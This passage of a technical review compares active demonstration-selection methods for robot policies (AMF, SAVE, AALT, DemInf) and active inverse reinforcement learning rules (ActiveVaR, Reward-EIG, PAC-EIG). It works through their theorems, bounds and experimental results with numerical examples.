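Bagatella and colleagues prove a second theorem that does not assume that the dynamics, reward and value function are smooth. It instead requires the expert's noise to have a smooth distribution, such as a normal distribution, so that shifting the distribution slightly changes its probabilities only slightly. The rate is again $\gamma_{Hn}/\sqrt n$, but the bound holds on average over the demonstrations the expert might produce, and it compares the imitator with the noisy expert instead of the ideal one.

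Noise helps because it smooths out jumps in the expected reward. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 if it is at least 0 and nothing otherwise. Without noise, the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when the action reaches 0. If normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts every action, the expected reward changes gradually with the intended action, with a slope of at most about 4. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope can reach about 40, so the constant in the theorem is worse for a steadier expert.

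The printed theorem seems to need a correction because it compares a noisy expert with an imitator that acts without noise. In the example, suppose the expert intends an action of 0 and the imitator chooses $-0.001$. The noisy expert succeeds half the time and the imitator never does, although their intended actions are almost identical. If the same noise is added to the imitator's action, the imitator succeeds 49.6% of the time. The bound therefore makes sense only if both act with noise, though a robot's owner would probably prefer it to act without noise.

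This theorem avoids the faulty step because both sides of the variance bound are averages over past demonstrations. It also has no factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. It still assumes diminishing informativeness and divides by $\tau_{\min}$, so it does not give a finite bound for most continuous state spaces either.

### Comparison with uniform sampling

Neither theorem shows that AMF needs fewer demonstrations than a learner that picks tasks at random. The same argument also applies to random choice. With $K$ tasks, the average score is at least $1/K$ of the highest score, so a random task provides, on average, at least $1/K$ of the information that the best task would. Under the same assumptions, the bound on $\Gamma_n$ becomes $K$ times larger and the bound on the lost return becomes $\sqrt K$ times larger, or about 2.2 times with five tasks. The dependence on $n$ is unchanged.

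Even that factor does not establish an advantage, because both results are upper limits. If one learner loses at most 10 units of return and another at most 22, the second may still lose less.

Proving that AMF has an advantage over uniform sampling would require a lower bound on the loss under uniform sampling that exceeds the upper bound under AMF. This cannot hold for every problem, because AMF itself divides the demonstrations almost equally when all the tasks are unrelated, equally uncertain and equally important. The proof would have to be limited to a class of problems where the tasks differ, such as those where pre-training left out some tasks.

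A simple case suggests what such a result could look like. Suppose a robot has five single-step tasks and already knows four of them perfectly. The fifth action and the label noise each have variance 1. After 20 demonstrations, AMF has requested the fifth task every time and reduced the action's variance to 1/21, or about 0.05. A learner that divides the demonstrations equally among the tasks has seen the fifth task four times and has a variance of 1/5.

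That difference implies a difference in return only under a further assumption. A smooth value function limits how much an action error can reduce the return, but it sets no minimum, and the fifth action might have no effect on the reward. The proof would need to assume that errors in the uncertain actions reduce the return by at least a certain amount. It would also have to exclude problems where greedy selection fails, such as those where a demonstration is useful only in combination with another.

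## Measured results with robot policies

No theorem shows that AMF needs fewer demonstrations than uniform sampling, so any evidence of an advantage has to come from experiments. In Bagatella and colleagues' experiments, AMF clearly beat uniform sampling when pre-training had covered only some of the target tasks, but it had little or no advantage when pre-training had covered them evenly.

### AMF against uniform sampling

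In the simplest experiment, a point moves from the centre of a circle to one of 12 targets on its edge. The Gaussian-process policy started with 12 noisy demonstrations, and AMF and a learner that picked tasks at random then each requested 40 more. When the initial demonstrations covered every target once, AMF's return rose only slightly faster than the random learner's. AMF's lead grew as Bagatella and colleagues concentrated the 12 initial demonstrations on fewer targets, down to a single one.

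The experiments tested neural networks on two simulated robot arms. The five FrankaKitchen tasks were turning a knob on, turning it off, and opening a hinged cabinet, a sliding cabinet and a microwave. The four Metaworld tasks were moving a cup to either of two positions and opening or closing a tap. Pre-training used about 15 demonstrations, covering either all the tasks or only about half of them. Each learner then collected 20 more demonstrations, one at a time. In a version that used camera images instead of measured positions, learners collected two demonstrations in each of ten rounds.

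Robomimic was a harder test, with four long manipulation tasks, skilled human demonstrators and a diffusion policy. Each request returned 20 demonstrations of the chosen task.

| Experiment | Target tasks | New demonstrations | Pre-training covered some tasks | Pre-training covered tasks evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point | 12 | 40 | clear gain | slight gain |
| FrankaKitchen | 5 | 20 | clear gain | about equal |
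| Metaworld | 4 | 20 | clear gain | about equal |
| Robomimic | 4 | 20 per request | gain | weaker effect |
| WidowX arm with Octo | tasks well covered in pre-training | 10 | not tested | no distinguishable gain |

Bagatella and colleagues present these results as learning curves, averaged over 10 random seeds with 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the more common 95% intervals. AMF used the adaptive prior, which limits forgetting by blending in a frozen policy. One version of the uniform learner also used it, which separates the effect of choosing tasks from the effect of blending.

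The Octo experiment was very unlikely to show a gain, because Octo's pre-training data already contained many demonstrations of the tasks. The new demonstrations were Octo's own successful attempts, which can make a policy more consistent but contain no behaviour it could not already produce. The experiment also had only five rounds of two demonstrations, and its evaluation was noisier than in the other experiments. It shows that AMF can run on a large policy, but provides little evidence about whether AMF would help such a policy learn new tasks.

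### How much of the gain is rebalancing

In one FrankaKitchen setting, the policy had been trained on eight demonstrations of each of two tasks and none of the other three. All learners first received one new demonstration of each of the five tasks, which left 15 requests. A learner that used all 15 on the three missing tasks would end with six new demonstrations of each, while uniform sampling would provide four on average.

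With 15 independent random draws from five tasks, there is also about a 10% chance that at least one of the three missing tasks gets nothing beyond its initial demonstration. Cycling through the tasks would prevent this without any estimate of uncertainty. Some of AMF's advantage could therefore come from avoiding unlucky draws, and a comparison with a fixed equal split would show whether it does.

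Bagatella and colleagues compared AMF with a rule that required knowing how often each task had appeared in pre-training. The rule always requested the task with the fewest demonstrations so far, counting both pre-training and fine-tuning. AMF matched its performance without using the pre-training counts. This is useful because the owner of a pre-trained robot usually does not have those counts. The matching performance also means that rebalancing alone could explain most or all of the measured gain in these experiments.

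AMF's choices differed from rebalancing. In Metaworld, it requested demonstrations of closing the tap more often than of opening it, although pre-training had included similar numbers of both. Bagatella and colleagues attribute this to a larger expected reduction in uncertainty. But the preference may not have improved the policy, and any improvement was too small for AMF to outperform the counting rule.

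In the experiments with even pre-training, the tasks had equal counts, so AMF had no imbalance to correct and could gain only by finding harder tasks or tasks that help with others. It gained little, even though final success rates ranged from about 70% to 100% across tasks, which suggests that some were harder than others. A sharper test would use tasks with equal counts but very different difficulty, or several tasks that share most of their actions.

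### Choosing tasks by how often the robot fails

Bagatella and colleagues did not compare AMF with a learner that requests whichever task its policy fails most often. They measured success in simulation with 50 attempts per task, but used the results only for evaluation. On a real robot, 50 attempts at each of five tasks would take far more supervision than recording one demonstration. Ten attempts per task would take less, but at a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate would be 16 percentage points.

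Even rough estimates might be enough, because a robot will probably fail almost every attempt at a task that pre-training left out. Another option, which needs little computation, would be to use the policy's prediction error on the initial demonstrations. AMF already computes that error as part of its loss gradients, so comparing AMF with this simpler method would show what the rest of AMF's calculation adds.

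We can't tell from a low success rate how much a demonstration would help. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) predicts how much a policy's performance would improve with more data on each factor that varies in its environment. In *GUILD* (2026), a vision-language model proposes scenes, object placements and tasks, guided by estimates of how much earlier demonstrations influenced performance. Both methods aim to improve performance directly rather than to gain information about the policy.

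*RECALL* selected five tasks with low success rates and tested where their demonstrations should start. It used π0-FAST, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. The policy initially succeeded in 59.8% of 500 attempts. Adding demonstrations from the usual starting states raised this to 60.2%, while adding the same number from the first uncertain state in each attempt raised it to 72.4%.

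The difference between the two kinds of demonstration was statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but the test accounts only for variation between attempts and ignores differences between training runs. The gain was smaller when the experimenters kept the original dataset's scaling of inputs and actions. Recording demonstrations from every uncertain state instead of only the first reached 68.4%, which was not significantly different from 72.4%.

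The full gain depended on mixing in the old training data. When the experimenters trained only on the demonstrations from the first uncertain states, at the usual learning rate, overall success peaked at 28.4%, and the policy almost never succeeded at the five tasks it was meant to improve on. These demonstrations start partway through a task, so they do not show the policy how to reach that point. A much lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but overall success reached only 62.8%.

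### A test with generalist policies

Römer and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the AMF paper, ran experiments that gave AMF a better opportunity to help a large policy. They used the same ten LIBERO tasks, but the initial training data covered only three of them, along with 30 tasks from other collections. Each learner then requested 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds.

The table gives the area under the learning curve, a score that increases with both faster learning and higher final success. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

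| Selection rule | SmolVLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.6 ± 2.2 | 54.2 ± 2.5 |
| Visually diverse starting scenes | 45.5 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 0.8 |
| AMF | 45.6 ± 3.3 | 55.6 ± 1.4 |
| SAVE | 52.3 ± 2.2 | 61.1 ± 3.5 |

With SmolVLA (550 million parameters) and FastWAM (6 billion), AMF scored only 1.0 and 1.4 points above random selection, well within the variation between seeds, although seven of the ten target tasks were missing from the initial data. Its results with small networks were stronger in similar conditions. Römer and colleagues conclude that AMF does not scale well to generalist policies.

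SAVE, the paper's own rule for scoring starting scenes, uses two copies of the policy, fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. At each step from random noise to an action, it measures how differently the copies would adjust the same half-formed action. Two well-trained copies can each generate both routes around a pillar and still agree, but they would disagree at an unfamiliar cupboard.

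This measure also tracked task success better than six alternatives. The rank correlation between low uncertainty and high success was between 0.44 and 0.71 for the three generalist policies. Unlike AMF, SAVE does not try to calculate what can be learned about one task from another. Better uncertainty estimates may therefore matter more for generalist policies than that calculation.

This can't be determined from the comparison because the methods differ in several ways. SAVE also chose the starting scene for each demonstration and picked tasks with some randomness. In a separate test with SmolVLA, choosing tasks by uncertainty raised final success by 11.1 percentage points over choosing them at random. Choosing the most uncertain starting scene for each task added 3.4 points over a random scene. AMF used gradients from only the last layer, so a different approximation might have done better.

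The comparison also did not include a rule based on demonstration counts. Such a rule would have identified the seven missing tasks and might have achieved much of SAVE's gain.

Römer and colleagues tested SAVE and alternative methods on a real robot, which had to place a bowl, stack bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE scored 47% on average, with partial credit for completed steps, and the best alternative scored 39%. They did not test AMF on the real robot.

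### Demonstrations that connect behaviours

A robot may also be unable to do a task because it lacks a short connection between things it already knows how to do. Jacobson and colleagues designed their simulated canister shelf to test this case. Each task was to retrieve three coloured canisters in a specified order, and six shelf arrangements and twelve orders made 72 tasks. The 24 initial demonstrations included every arrangement and every order, but only in combinations where the arrangement already suited the order, so the robot had not seen the other 48 combinations.

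Their method, AALT (Adaptive Agents via Latent Topologies), builds a map of what the robot can do:

1. Train a network to represent each camera image by the effects of actions from that state, and group similar states.
2. Keep the groups where demonstrations begin, end, meet or separate as "hubs". Connect two hubs if a demonstration goes from one to the other.
3. Estimate the reliability of each connection, which is the probability that the policy can carry it out.
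4. For each missing connection, calculate how much adding it would improve the robot's best routes to its goals. Request the connection with the largest average improvement over the target tasks.

The reliability of a route is the product of the reliabilities of its connections. For a task with start $s_0$ and goal $g$, AALT uses the best available route,

$$R(s_0,g)=\max_P\prod_{e\in P}r_e,$$

where $P$ is a route from the start to the goal and $r_e$ is the reliability of connection $e$. Suppose a new bridge with reliability 0.8 joins two existing connections with reliability 0.9 each. The complete route has reliability $0.9\times0.8\times0.9=0.648$. If this gives 12 of the 72 equally likely tasks their first route, the bridge scores $12\times0.648/72=0.108$. The length of the demonstration and the policy's uncertainty about its actions do not enter the score.

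Jacobson and colleagues compared AALT with two versions of AMF. One requested whole tasks, and the other chose among the same bridges as AALT and planned with the same map. They also tested a learner that picked bridges at random. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Learner | Tasks solved before requests | Tasks solved afterwards | Demonstrations | Expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AALT | 42 | 72 (100%) | 3 | 5 |
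| Random bridges | 42 | 63.8 (88.6%) | 20 | 98.0 |
| AMF with bridges | 42 | 59.4 (82.5%) | 20 | 118.6 |
| AMF with whole tasks | 33 | 33.8 (46.9%) | 20 | 171.6 |

AALT's three requests made 12, 10 and 8 more tasks possible. The map helped even before any requests, since the three learners that used it started with 42 solved tasks instead of 33.

AMF with bridges did worse than random selection by an average of 6.1 percentage points, but the difference is uncertain. The standard deviations were 4.0 points for AMF and 9.9 for random bridges, so with five seeds each, the difference has a standard error of about 4.8 points. AALT's advantage over both is much clearer. At the end, AMF with bridges still had no route for an average of 8.4 tasks, and the policy failed to carry out an available route for another 4.2.

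However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of AMF's criterion. AMF is supposed to weight actions by how often the expert uses them in the target tasks, but the bridge version averaged uncertainty uniformly over known connections and possible bridges, whether or not the 72 tasks needed them. AALT's score used the target tasks directly. The two scores therefore differed in their weighting, as well as in whether they rewarded information or connections.

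The version with whole tasks repeated an earlier request in 49 of its 100 calls. The expert was a search program, so a repeated request with the same shelf arrangement probably produced the same or very similar actions. An accurate calculation of information gain should give such a repeat very little value, so the repeats may be due more to the approximation than to the criterion. This learner also lost an average of 8.0 of the 33 tasks it could initially solve, which cancelled almost all of the 8.8 it gained. Jacobson and colleagues replaced AMF's adaptive prior with training on all the old demonstrations, but that did not prevent the losses.

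The simulation also removes much of the difficulty of robot manipulation. If a chosen move is geometrically possible, the canister goes straight to its destination, and the grasp never fails. A filter based on the simulator's exact state removes impossible moves before any learner chooses. These simplifications suit AALT because failures come mostly from missing connections. Jacobson and colleagues say that a rule based on policy uncertainty may be better when the individual skills are hard to learn. AALT also chooses greedily, so it can overlook two bridges that open a route only when used together.

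### Selecting from demonstrations already recorded

A robot's owner may instead have a large collection of demonstrations and need to decide which ones to keep. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, used mutual information for this problem, but between the states and actions in the data:

$$\mathcal{I}(S;A)=\mathcal{H}(A)-\mathcal{H}(A\mid S).$$

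The measure is high when the actions vary overall but are predictable from the state. If nine people pass a pillar on the left and a tenth passes on the right, the tenth demonstration makes the action there harder to predict, so it would probably get a low score even if the person reached the destination safely. This score favours demonstrations that fit a consistent pattern, whereas AMF would request a demonstration to learn something new about the expert.

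The method, DemInf, first compresses states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers. It then estimates each state-action pair's contribution to the mutual information from its distances to other pairs, and averages the contributions over each demonstration. Averaging keeps necessary but unpredictable moments, such as closing the gripper, in the data.

Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on Robomimic data from people with different levels of skill. In a task of moving a can, a policy trained on the filtered demonstrations did more than 10% better than one trained on all of them. In a harder task of placing a nut on a peg, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on using all the data. When a real arm had to put a pen in a cup, however, training on every demonstration worked slightly better than filtering with DemInf, even though half contained deliberate mistakes.

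Selecting the demonstrations that caused the most disagreement among five policies worked poorly, especially with recordings from inexperienced volunteers. Policies can disagree because they have yet to learn something, but in a collection of mixed quality they can also disagree because a demonstration is clumsy. AMF's experiments mostly avoided this problem by using scripts, trained policies or skilled people as experts. A robot owner who gives clumsy demonstrations could use AMF to choose tasks, then a method like DemInf to discard poor recordings. However, DemInf can give a good score to a demonstration full of long pauses, because a paused robot is highly predictable.

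## Information about rewards and regret instead of actions

AMF's criterion gives uncertainty about an action the same weight whether a mistake would break a glass or waste a second. To judge how serious a mistake is, a learner needs some idea of what the expert is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. The learner can then choose queries by what they would reveal about the reward, or about the learner's own regret, which is the return it loses by not acting optimally.

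### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A demonstration rarely determines the reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. The Bayesian approach, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each explanation that fits.

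The learner starts with a prior $p(r)$ over reward functions and a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward. Let $Q_r^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward is $r$. The usual model is a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_r^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta Q_r^*(s,b)\big)}.$$

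With $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches perfect play. After demonstrations $D$, the probability of each reward function is

$$p(r\mid D)\ \propto\ p(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi_r(a\mid s).$$

Suppose in the toy world either the kitchen or the pantry gives a reward of 1 per step, and the learner considers both equally likely. The discount factor is 1/2, the process has no fixed end, and $\beta=4$. Turning towards the rewarding room is worth 0.75 more than turning away from it, so the expert turns the right way with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})\approx0.95$. A single "left" from the expert in the hall therefore raises the probability that the kitchen is the rewarding room from 50% to 95%. The learner is now also 95% sure that the best action in the pantry is to leave, although it has never seen the expert act there. A learner that models each room's action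 separately would have learned nothing about the pantry.

In this model, a label also provides more information where a mistake would cause more regret, because the expert makes fewer mistakes there. A label in the hall provides 0.72 bits about the reward, while one in the pantry provides only 0.30 bits because a wrong choice there causes a regret of at most 0.5.

How far an expert's answer generalises depends on which rewards the learner considers. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a sufficiently rich set of rewards can make any policy optimal. If the learner considers every policy possible, they argue, the expert's action in one state implies nothing about its action in any other, so active selection can hardly help. A prior that makes some policies much more probable than others can reduce this problem.

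The learner also has to compute $Q_r^*$ for each candidate reward by planning, which requires the transition probabilities. All the rules below assume the learner knows them.

### Uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities

Lopes and colleagues proposed the first active version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. Each candidate reward implies a list $\Pi_s$ of the probabilities with which the expert would take each action in state $s$. The learner asks for a label in the state where it is most uncertain about this list:

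$$\alpha(s)=\mathcal{H}(\Pi_s\mid D).$$

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how this rule can favour a state where the learner already knows what to do. In one state, the first action earns 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second earns 1. In another, each of two actions independently earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. With $\beta=2$, the rule scores the first state at 1 bit and the second at 0.86, so the learner queries the expert in the first state, where the best action is already certain.

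A label in the first state would also provide almost no information about the reward. The expert takes the better action with probability 0.9997 in one case and 0.99999 in the other, so one label provides about 0.00015 bits, compared with 0.085 bits in the second state. The rule measures how uncertain the learner is about $\Pi_s$, but not how much of that uncertainty a label would remove.

The example does not work against the rule as Lopes and colleagues implemented it, because they sort each probability into intervals before computing the entropy. With ten equal intervals, the setting Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, 0.9997 and 0.99999 fall into the same interval, so the first state scores zero. A milder version still works. If the first action is better by either 0.25 or 1, the expert takes it with probability 0.62 or 0.88. These probabilities fall into different intervals,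 so the state scores 1 bit even though the best action is certain.

### Value at risk

Brown and colleagues score a state by how badly the learner's current policy might do from there. The learner finds the most probable reward function and the policy $\pi$ that is optimal for it. It then samples many other rewards from the posterior and computes the regret under each, $V_r^*(s)-V_r^{\pi}(s)$, where $V_r^*(s)$ is the best possible return from $s$ and $V_r^{\pi}(s)$ is the policy's return. The score is a high quantile of these losses, called the value at risk:

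$$\alpha(s)=\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\big(V_r^*(s)-V_r^{\pi}(s)\mid D\big).$$

If the policy loses 50 under ten of 100 sampled rewards and nothing under the rest, the value at risk is 50 (ignoring a margin for sampling error). If it loses 50 under only four of them, the value at risk is zero, so this measure can miss a large but rare loss.

The learner also uses the score as a stopping rule. It stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a threshold, which the user can set as a percentage of the optimal return. Entropy, measured in bits, gives no comparable indication of when a robot is safe to use.

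In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on the right-hand side of a grid has to cross a blue cell whichever way it goes. For the second label, the rule from 2009 selects a state beside the blue cells, where the expert's action is uncertain. The value-at-risk rule, ActiveVaR, selects a state elsewhere, because no action beside the blue cells lets the robot avoid crossing one. On random 8×8 grids, ActiveVaR reduced the lost return faster than either the 2009 rule or random choice. In a harder layout with a barrier, random choice needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

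ActiveVaR also takes little computation. In another experiment, the robot showed the expert a trajectory and asked which parts were good. The robot learned more per question with a rule based on information about the reward than with ActiveVaR, but that rule took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

The value at risk counts losses from later mistakes, so it can direct a question to the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues describe a robot that passes through two junctions. At the first, one action earns 2 and the other $-2$. At the second, one earns 10 and the other $-10$. The learner does not know which is which at either junction. With a discount factor of 0.9, wrong guesses at both would lose $4+0.9\times20=22$ from the first junction, while a wrong guess at the second would lose 20 from there. ActiveVaR therefore asks at the first. (Bajgar and colleagues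 print half these values, since they subtract the policy's average return instead of its worst, but the order is the same.)

If the robot starts at either junction with equal probability, its expected loss is 10.5. A reliable label at the first junction reduces this to 9.5, and a reliable label at the second reduces it to 1. However, if the expert answered with a whole demonstration, the first junction would be the right one to query, because the expert would go on to act at the second.

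### Action entropy and the jail

Kweon and colleagues (2023) chose start states for whole demonstrations. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learner's prediction of the expert's actions, averaged over the posterior. The score adds up the entropy of that prediction along an imagined trajectory:

$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}\mathcal{H}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big].$$

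This is only the first term of BALD, so it includes randomness that no demonstration can remove. Bajgar and colleagues built a 6×6 grid to show the consequence. The bottom-left corner is a "jail" that the robot can never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them uniformly at random. Each step of a demonstration that starts in the jail therefore has an entropy of $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions, and gets the maximum score.

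The learner learns nothing new from the demonstration, and the score stays the same. In the experiment, the learner asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and never learned which obstacles to avoid.

Less extreme ties also cause problems. If three actions are equally good and the learner knows it, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If one of two actions is best and the learner doesn't know which, the entropy is at most 1 bit, so the rule selects the state with the tie. On random grids without a jail, learning under this rule largely stalled after about 50 queries because the learner kept querying states where several actions were similarly good.

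The jail scores zero under any rule that subtracts the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the expert policy, so it doesn't count against AMF's criterion. A neural approximation of such a rule could still fail there if its uncertainty estimate doesn't separate randomness in the expert's choices from the learner's ignorance.

### Information about the reward

Bajgar and colleagues propose two rules that use mutual information. The first, Reward-EIG, takes the reward function as its target:

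$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathcal{I}(\tau;r\mid s_0,D)=\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0,D)\big].$$

The rule compares a trajectory's probability under one reward with its average probability over all rewards. The jail scores zero, because a trajectory there is equally probable under every reward.

The score treats the trajectory as a single answer. In the toy world, a label in the hall provides 0.725 bits about which room gives the reward, and a separate label in the kitchen would provide 0.300. These add up to 1.025 bits, but there is only one bit to learn. A demonstration containing both the turn in the hall and the next action provides 0.788 bits. The second action adds only 0.063 because the learner is already fairly sure of the room after the first.

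Reward-EIG suits researchers who want to know the reward itself, for example to find out what motivates a mouse in a maze. If the aim is only to act well, it can waste queries. A robot that already knows to avoid lava won't act any better after learning whether the penalty is 60 or 80, but Reward-EIG still counts this as information.

### From regret to PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues choose queries for the information they give about regret, because they judge that finding the query that would leave the lowest expected regret takes too much computation. For every candidate query, the learner would have to go through each possible demonstration, update its beliefs, plan a new policy and evaluate it.

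Choosing queries for their information about total regret does not work. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and two others return 50 and $-100$, but the learner does not know which is which. The risky actions each return $-25$ on average, so the learner takes the safe one. Its regret is then certain to be 50, so no query can provide information about it, even though one label could show the learner how to earn 50.

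The solution is to compare the apprentice's action (the apprentice is the learner's current policy, $\pi^A$) with each alternative separately. Bajgar and colleagues call the amount by which an alternative would have been better the immediate regret:

$$R^*(s,a)=\max\{0,\ Q_r^*(s,a)-Q_r^*(s,\pi^A(s))\}.$$

Immediate regret measures only the loss from the present choice, because both of its terms assume optimal play afterwards. In the example above, the immediate regret relative to each risky action is 50 or 0, and the learner does not know which, so a label is informative. Immediate regret is 4 or 0 at the first junction and 20 or 0 at the second, so the second junction no longer adds to the first one's score.

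Bajgar and colleagues then sort each immediate regret into one of three categories:

$$E_{s,a}=\begin{cases}\text{correct} & \text{if } R^*(s,a)=0,\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0<R^*(s,a)<\epsilon(1-\gamma),\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } R^*(s,a)\ge\epsilon(1-\gamma).\end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the total regret the user will accept. The threshold includes the factor $1-\gamma$ because, if every step loses less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total is less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\epsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.01.

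The second rule, PAC-EIG, asks for the demonstration with the most information about the whole table $E$ of these categories:

$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathcal{I}(\tau;E\mid s_0,D).$$

A policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, according to the learner's current beliefs, its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Once the learner is certain to avoid the lava, the exact penalty no longer affects $E$, so PAC-EIG gives no value to information about it.

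PAC-EIG chooses queries using an apprentice that takes the action most likely to be optimal. In the example with the safe action, this apprentice would take one of the risky actions instead. That is acceptable for a policy used only to score queries, but a robot's owner would want a different policy for actual use.

### Weighting by the apprentice's occupancy

PAC-EIG as defined tries to get every state right, including those the robot will never visit. But the apprentice's total regret is

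$$\sum_s \nu(s)\,R^*(s),$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the apprentice's discounted occupancy without the factor $1-\gamma$, and $R^*(s)$ is the immediate regret relative to the best action in $s$. If the robot starts at the first junction and guesses wrong at both, this gives $1\times4+0.9\times20=22$, as before. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a variant, νPAC-EIG, that multiplies each immediate regret by the occupancy of its state before sorting it into a category.

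AMF uses the expert's occupancy, which the learner has to guess. The learner can calculate the apprentice's occupancy exactly, since it knows the dynamics and its own policy. Weighting by the apprentice's occupancy also includes the pantry if the apprentice might enter it. A room that the apprentice wrongly avoids still matters, because turning towards it in the hall would have been better.

Multiplying the immediate regret by the occupancy has less effect than it seems to. A positive regret stays positive when multiplied by any positive occupancy, so the three categories still separate it from zero. A state that the apprentice visits one time in a million can contribute as much information as before. In the conference version of the paper, Bajgar and colleagues instead multiply the information from each step by the occupancy, which does discount rarely visited states.

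### Estimating the scores

The learner estimates PAC-EIG from samples:

1. Draw many sets of $Q^*$ values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples from a distribution by taking random steps.
2. Convert each set into its table $E$.
3. For each set, simulate an expert demonstration from the candidate start state.
4. Compare the demonstration's probability under the sets that share the same table with its probability under all the sets, and average the logarithm of the ratio.

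The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. Reward-EIG uses the same procedure without the tables.

The fourth step becomes unreliable when the tables are large. A grid with 100 states and five actions has 400 entries that can vary, and Bajgar and colleagues used about 500 samples, so nearly every sample may have a unique table. The table then identifies the sample, and the estimate measures information about the $Q^*$ values themselves, much as Reward-EIG does. The conference version suggests counting only the entries for states near the simulated trajectory, which would let more samples share a table.

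Drawing the samples takes almost all the computing time, from 5 seconds per query on the smallest grid to about 5 minutes on the largest. Bajgar and colleagues also tried variational inference, a faster approximation, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing queries.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper by the same group, reduces the number of simulated demonstrations. The learner simulates more demonstrations from the start states that might still have the highest score, instead of equally many from every start state. This matched the simpler method with about half as many simulations.

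### The bound for PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using PAC-EIG eventually meets the PAC standard. If no policy meets it yet, the apprentice has more than a $\delta$ chance of a regret of at least $\epsilon$. A regret that large requires an immediate regret of at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ in some state, so at least one of the $|\mathcal S|$ states has such an immediate regret with probability at least $\delta/|\mathcal S|$.

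In that state, the apprentice's action also has a fair chance of being optimal, at least $1/|\mathcal A|$ with $|\mathcal A|$ actions, because the apprentice picks the action most likely to be so. The expert behaves differently in the two cases. If some alternative is better by $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the expert takes it at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often as the apprentice's action. If the apprentice's action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as any alternative. A label therefore provides at least

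$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4|\mathcal A|^2(|\mathcal A|-1)^3|\mathcal S|}$$

nats about the categories. The middle category keeps the other two apart. With only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", two regrets on either side of the threshold could produce almost identical behaviour.

The total entropy of the categories over all possible apprentices is at most $\ln(3)\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ nats. Dividing this by the minimum gain per label gives an upper limit on the expected number of labels.

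For the largest grid in the experiments, with 100 states, five actions, $\beta=4$, a threshold of 0.01 and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about nine trillion labels. The constants in the conference version give about 360 billion. The learner in the experiment needed about 50 labels. The limit is so high partly because an expert with $\beta=4$ chooses an action that is better by 0.01 only 1.04 times as often as the worse one.

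The theorem is useful mainly as proof that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in a jail. It does not show that PAC-EIG is better than querying at random. A random query picks the informative state with probability $1/|\mathcal S|$, so the same argument gives random querying a limit only $|\mathcal S|$ times higher.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known dynamics, an expert who is exactly Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, and a learner that computes its beliefs and scores exactly. It covers only the unweighted rule. The guarantee concerns the learner's beliefs, so if the prior excludes the true reward, the learner can satisfy the PAC standard with a poor policy.

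Bajgar and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrations, but Melo and Lopes had proved a bound with a noisy expert in 2013. Their method asks in states where the remaining candidate rewards disagree most about the best action. It identifies the right candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

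labels, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\lambda$ depends on the expert's noise and on how well the available queries separate the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this is about 100 labels.

That bound also needs strong conditions. Each candidate must have a single best action in every state, and any two states must be linked by a chain in which neighbours differ under only one candidate. The second condition fails if every policy is possible. The 2013 bound concerns finding the right candidate, while the 2025 bound concerns low regret.

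### Gridworld results

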